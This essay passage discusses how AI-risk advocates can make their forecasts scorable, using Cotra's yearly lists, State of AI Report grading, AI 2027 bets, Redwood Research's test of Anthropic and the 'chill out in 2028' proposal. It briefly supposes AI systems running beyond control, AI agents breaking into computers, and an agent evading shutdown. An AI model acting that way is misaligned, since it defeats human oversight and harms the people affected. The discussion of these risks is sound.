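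Alternatively, an advocate could publish ten independent 40% forecasts together and say beforehand that at least three should come true. This has an 83% chance of happening if the advocate's probabilities are right, but only a 7% chance if the audience is right that each forecast has a 10% chance. Even readers who ignore probabilities could then judge the advocate on one clear prediction, which would probably come true. But it is hard to find ten AI forecasts that don't all depend on whether scaling continues.

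### Yearly lists

Cotra's list for 2026 gives a probability or a range for nearly every forecast, so readers can score those forecasts however they turn out. For example, it gives a median of $110 billion for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in December 2026, with a 20% chance of less than $60 billion and a 20% chance of more than $300 billion.

The list also includes disasters. Cotra gave a 0.5% chance that by the end of 2026 a population of AI systems would be running beyond anyone's control and even the US military couldn't stop it. If this doesn't happen, Cotra loses only 0.005 on the logarithmic score for that forecast. Cotra published it partly because some people assume that "doomers" must expect superintelligence to kill everyone at once, and wrote that "most likely nothing too crazy" would happen that year. Anyone who accuses Cotra of predicting doom for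 2026 will be easy to refute. More advocates could protect themselves this way with almost no risk.

Grading the list was harder than writing it. In August, Planned Obsolescence reported that two AI models used to help grade it gave different answers on whether AI could organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests. One answered that this had probably happened without anyone documenting it. Another forecast was about AI writing a paper good enough for a top mathematics or computer science journal. AI had found proofs of more than a dozen open questions, but several readers doubted that it could explain them well enough to write the paper alone. The original wording didn't make clear that Cotra had been thinking mainly of the mathematics.

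The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has a longer record, with graded predictions going back to 2019, but it gives no probabilities. The State of AI Report (2026) counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 predictions, so 48% came true in full. It argues that this is better than it looks because most of the predictions were of unlikely events. Some were, but one hit was a prediction that no self-driving car company would drive more than 15 million miles in 2019, when the leader drove 1.45 million. Without probabilities, a safe prediction like that counts as much as a bold one, so readers can't tell whether 48% is good.

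The record is still useful because it shows where the authors go wrong. They scored 75% on the AI industry but only 38% on geopolitics and 38% on investment, counting partial hits as half and including lists up to 2024. Geopolitics and investment had only four predictions each. Many of the misses were right but early. In 2018 the authors predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become part of the trade war between America and China. They marked this as a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls.

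The State of AI Report has earned some trust by grading its own predictions strictly. *2025 State of AI Report and Predictions* describes becoming confident in the grading after the report gave itself five out of ten on a list where another reader thought it could have claimed seven or eight. The report was more lenient when it counted a prediction of more than $100 million for "dedicated AI Alignment organisations" as a hit because Anthropic had raised up to $4 billion, although Anthropic spends much of its money building commercial AI. Readers can spot this because the report publishes a reason for every grade, which any advocate could also do.

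### Scenarios and bets

A detailed scenario can reach far more people than a list of forecasts, as *AI 2027* did, but it is harder to score, and readers may pay more attention to its date than to its contents. Kokotajlo and colleagues chose a single concrete story because they found most claims about the future frustratingly vague. *The future of AI*, from the European think tank CFG, instead offers five scenarios, from a new slump in AI to an intelligence explosion. Having several scenarios makes sense for a government that wants to test its plans against different futures. But one of the five will probably look roughly right whatever happens, so CFG can't earn a reputation for foresight from them unless it says how likely each one is.

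A public bet has a date, a named opponent and usually a judge. In April 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues announced two. Diego Basch bet them $100 at even odds that AI would not reach their "superhuman coder" milestone by the end of 2028, with the software executive Guillermo Rauch as judge. Jan Kulveit bet that *AI 2027* would be less accurate than Kokotajlo's 2021 essay. Kulveit will win $100 if he is right in April 2028 and pay $800 if he is wrong, so the bet made sense for him only if he was at least 89% sure. The post announcing the bets includes the complaint that these odds are "basically giving money away to Jan", which suggests that at least one member of the team thought the new scenario had less than an 11% chance of matching the old essay's accuracy. Readers would probably not have learned of this doubt from the scenario itself.

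Bets have two drawbacks for this purpose. Most of the offers the team received depended on whether an intelligence explosion would happen in 2027 or 2028, so winning ten would show little more than winning one. The team therefore asked for conditional bets on what would follow such an explosion. These would bear more directly on risk, but nobody wins or loses if the explosion doesn't happen.

The other drawback is that someone who expects doom, or unlimited wealth, has no use for winnings paid afterwards. The usual solution is for the sceptic to pay first. Suppose a sceptic pays $100 now and the advocate promises to return $200 in four years if the world is still normal. Repaying a $100 bank loan at 5% a year would take only about $122, so the advocate should borrow first. One reader made the same point under the forum post in which Kokotajlo and colleagues presented their scenario. The reader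 offered to bet up to $10,000, but suggested waiting until loans were no longer the better deal. Refusing a bet is therefore weak evidence that an advocate is insincere.

### Forecasts from outside the campaign

An advocate could also leave the forecasting to people who don't campaign. If their forecast fails, the campaign loses less, and if it succeeds, opponents can't so easily say the forecaster wanted to scare people. But the forecasters will receive most of the credit for a success.

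The AI Futures Project, the organisation behind *AI 2027*, partly separates forecasting from advocacy. It ranks being correct first, explaining its ideas to a wide audience second and reaching powerful people perhaps third. According to its *About Us* page, it took independent forecasts from FutureSearch and pays $100 to anyone who finds an error in its work. But Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, also urges companies and governments to slow AI down, and few listeners will distinguish between his roles as forecaster and advocate.

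Advocates may soon be able to get much more independent forecasts cheaply. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. Hiring a team of superforecasters used to cost thousands of dollars and take weeks. An advocate could now publish an AI system's forecast beside their own on the same day, which would give people who later grade the advocate's forecast a comparison they usually lack. Researchers still need to find out how well these systems handle less ordinary questions, such as how one event would change the chance of another. An audience that distrusts AI may also be unimpressed by a comparison with an AI forecast.

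### Saying in advance what would count as failure

If an advocate waits until after the deadline to say what would count as failure, critics will suspect an excuse. Sometimes an outsider can say it before the deadline. In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House that it expected "powerful AI", as capable as Nobel Prize winners in most fields, in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research turned this into a test, in which the prediction will have failed if, at the start of July 2027, AI clearly can't automate any of three things: AI research, the remote part of scientific research at a typical company or laboratory, and most office jobs that people can do remotely.

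Redwood Research guessed that Anthropic meant a probability of about 50%, and gave its own as 6%. On those figures, the evidence would favour Anthropic by about 8 to 1 if the forecast came true, and Redwood Research by about 1.9 to 1 if it did not. Redwood Research also asked Anthropic for earlier forecasts on which the two would disagree, because waiting until 2027 would leave little time to change plans if Anthropic was right. Redwood Research has since admitted that it underestimated AI on software tasks whose results are easy to check. It had expected AI to manage such tasks when they were about four times as long as METR's, but put the figure at around 20 times in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*.

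In mid-2025, *Consider chilling out in 2028* proposed a test for the community of people on the forum LessWrong who worry about AI. If the situation in January 2028 felt "basically like it does today", they should stop and seriously reconsider their focus on doom. It compared this to a stop-loss order, an investor's standing instruction to sell if a price falls too far. It argued that the community had spent about two decades trying to frighten people into action, which had exhausted many of them and might even have sped AI up. Its author also feared that disaster might always seem to be just around the corner, and that if the forecast in *AI 2027* failed, people would say the warning had worked.

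The proposal doesn't define "basically like it does today", an obvious weakness that the author admitted. If the phrase refers to what AI can do, the condition has already failed, since AI could not yet solve hundreds of open mathematics problems in 2025. If it means that people are still predicting a disaster that hasn't happened, the condition may well hold in January 2028. Each side could therefore claim to have been right.

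Replies to *Consider chilling out in 2028* mainly objected to the date. One commenter said that most people they knew with fairly short timelines thought AGI was most likely to arrive between 2032 and 2037, so an uneventful 2028 would barely count against them. The arithmetic supports this. If an advocate gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by the start of 2028 and a sceptic gives it 2%, its absence will favour the sceptic by only about 1.2 to 1. If the advocate gives it an 80% chance by the end of 2037 and the sceptic gives it 20%, its absence then will favour the sceptic by 4 to 1.

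A fair date for reconsidering is one by which the advocate predicted the event would probably have happened. January 2028 has become quite a good date for Kokotajlo and Lifland, who in November 2026 expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. People with later dates could name earlier signs. One commenter suggested checking in 2027 and 2028 whether companies had begun to build training systems that use five gigawatts of power.

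An advocate should also say which belief would change if the forecast fails. If AGI doesn't arrive by the forecast date, the advocate might reasonably expect it later without thinking it any safer. But then the advocate needs a separate test for the belief that AI is dangerous, such as a forecast of how often AI will misbehave after companies try to fix the problem.

### The case for not forecasting at all

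Some people who take the danger seriously think advocates should avoid giving dates. If, as Russell said, the case for concern doesn't depend on the danger being imminent, there is little reason to tie it to a year that may pass without incident. One commenter on the 2028 proposal wrote that preventing harmful technology won't become less important "in 2028, or in any year". Choosing a moderate date may not help, because forecasts of early dates spread further than forecasts of later ones, and an advocate who says 2035 may share the blame when someone else's forecast of 2027 fails.

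Publishing a full range of dates and revising it on a schedule would make a change of date look less like a retreat, at least to people who follow the updates. Kokotajlo and colleagues plan to update theirs every quarter, and they subtitled their April 2026 update, which shortened their timelines, "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" Regular updates do little for someone who saw one video about *AI 2027*. An advocate who mainly addresses such people could forecast smaller events instead of AGI dates.

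Forecasts of powerful AI may also help the companies that build it, as Marcus argues. *SE Gyges' response to AI 2027* argues that the scenario's techno-thriller plot about a race with China drowns out its message about safety, so only readers who already care about safety will see that message as the main point. An official could finish the story wanting to win the race. This is a serious objection to forecasts of what AI will achieve. It applies less to forecasts of how AI will fail, since few companies would tell investors that their agents will break into strangers' computers. But forecasts of failure might still help these companies, because a frightening product can also seem impressive.

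A forecast that sounds like hype can still be correct. Todd recalls that many readers accused his March 2025 article of repeating the hype of AI executives, but AI progressed faster than he had projected. An advocate who leaves out an accurate forecast because it would please a company also withholds information that governments need.

The last objection is that people who want a good record will spend their time on whatever is easy to measure. Cotra admits picking tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. A list of such tasks may exaggerate how close AI is to replacing people in messier work. Short timelines can distort funding in a similar way. Another commenter on the 2028 proposal worried that if everyone pays for projects that would help within ten years, nobody will pay for those that need thirty, even if the consensus about AGI's arrival is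 right.

Advocates can limit the damage by including some messy questions and appointing judges for them in advance. Cotra's example of planning a wedding for 100 guests is messy because it takes months of dealing with caterers, photographers and relatives, but the couple could say afterwards whether it went well. For a question about risk, an advocate might name three security researchers, at least one of them a sceptic, to decide at the end of 2027 whether any AI agent had deliberately evaded an attempt to shut it down.
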